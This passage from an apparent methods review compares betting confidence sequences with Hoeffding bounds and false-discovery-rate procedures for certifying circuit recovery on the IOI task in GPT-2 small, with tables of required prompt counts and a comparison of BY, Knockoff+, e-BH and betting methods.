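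Asiaee tested both versions on IOI in GPT-2 small by restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads from the clean prompt. The table gives the number of prompts needed to show that average recovery is at least 0.90 or 0.95, with a limit of 2,000 prompts.

| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | At least 0.90, Hoeffding | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
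| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

For the 13-head circuit, betting needed about one eighteenth as many prompts as Hoeffding, and the saving across the paper's experiments was between 10-fold and 30-fold. Hoeffding is very conservative, and the paper's comparison does not include a t-test with a sample size fixed in advance. The saving also depends on the low variance of these scores, since restoring any of the circuits recovers nearly all the lost preference on most prompts. The effects of a single edge vary more across prompts relative to their mean, so the saving there would probably be smaller.

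In 500 simulated evaluations of the image classifier, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time, even with a check after every ten samples.

In GPT-2, three name mover heads already recover 96.4%, and the largest circuit adds less than one percentage point, so the results don't show that larger circuits are better. They also don't show that any of the circuits is special, because there are no matched random heads for comparison. As with the paired patching of residual-stream nodes, restoring heads close to the output can repair the answer without revealing much about the rest of the circuit.

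Setting negative scores to zero could make a single edge appear to have a positive average effect when it has none. Suppose an edge raises recovery by 0.1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, but its average clipped score is 0.05, and with enough prompts a confidence sequence for the clipped score would lie above zero. For edges, it would be better to let the score range from −1 to 1 and rescale it.

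Asiaee also considers evaluators who sample the interventions most likely to fail. The more the sampling favours an intervention, the less weight its result gets, so the estimate still applies to the original $\Pi$. This weighting preserved validity, but adaptive sampling did not reduce the number of samples needed on average. The better of two adaptive schemes needed a median of 118 samples to show that one network fell below a target, while random sampling needed 88. Random sampling was also faster than both schemes at showing that another network met its target.

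Each of these sequences is valid only for one circuit or edge chosen in advance, so the best-looking of many is still subject to the winner's curse. Asiaee recommends dividing $\delta$ by the number of components, dropping weak candidates early, or using e-values to control the false discovery rate, but doesn't run a corrected scan. Dividing $\delta$ is practical with betting. For 9,504 edges, the product has to reach about 190,000 instead of 20, but because the product grows roughly exponentially, this takes only about four times as many prompts per edge.

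The table compares the four procedures as a researcher would use them on edges or features.

| Procedure | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BY | Valid p-values and a list of tests fixed in advance | FDR at most $q$ under any dependence between tests | A level 4.5 times stricter for 50 tests and 9.7 times stricter for 9,504 |
| Knockoff+ | A known joint distribution of the features, with copies made without the outcome | FDR at most $q$ among features said to add information about the outcome | Good copies are hard to make for sparse features, and the result doesn't predict the effect of an intervention |
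| e-BH | Valid e-values and an upper limit on the number of tests, or DISCO's restrictions on the search | FDR at most $\alpha$ under any dependence, with evidence gathered in stages | Much less power than BY on a single batch of p-values, and new prompts for every adaptive step |
| Betting confidence sequence | Scores in a fixed range, and prompts drawn independently from a stated distribution | Intervals that all contain the true mean, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ | Wider intervals than for a fixed sample size, and a further correction when scanning many edges |
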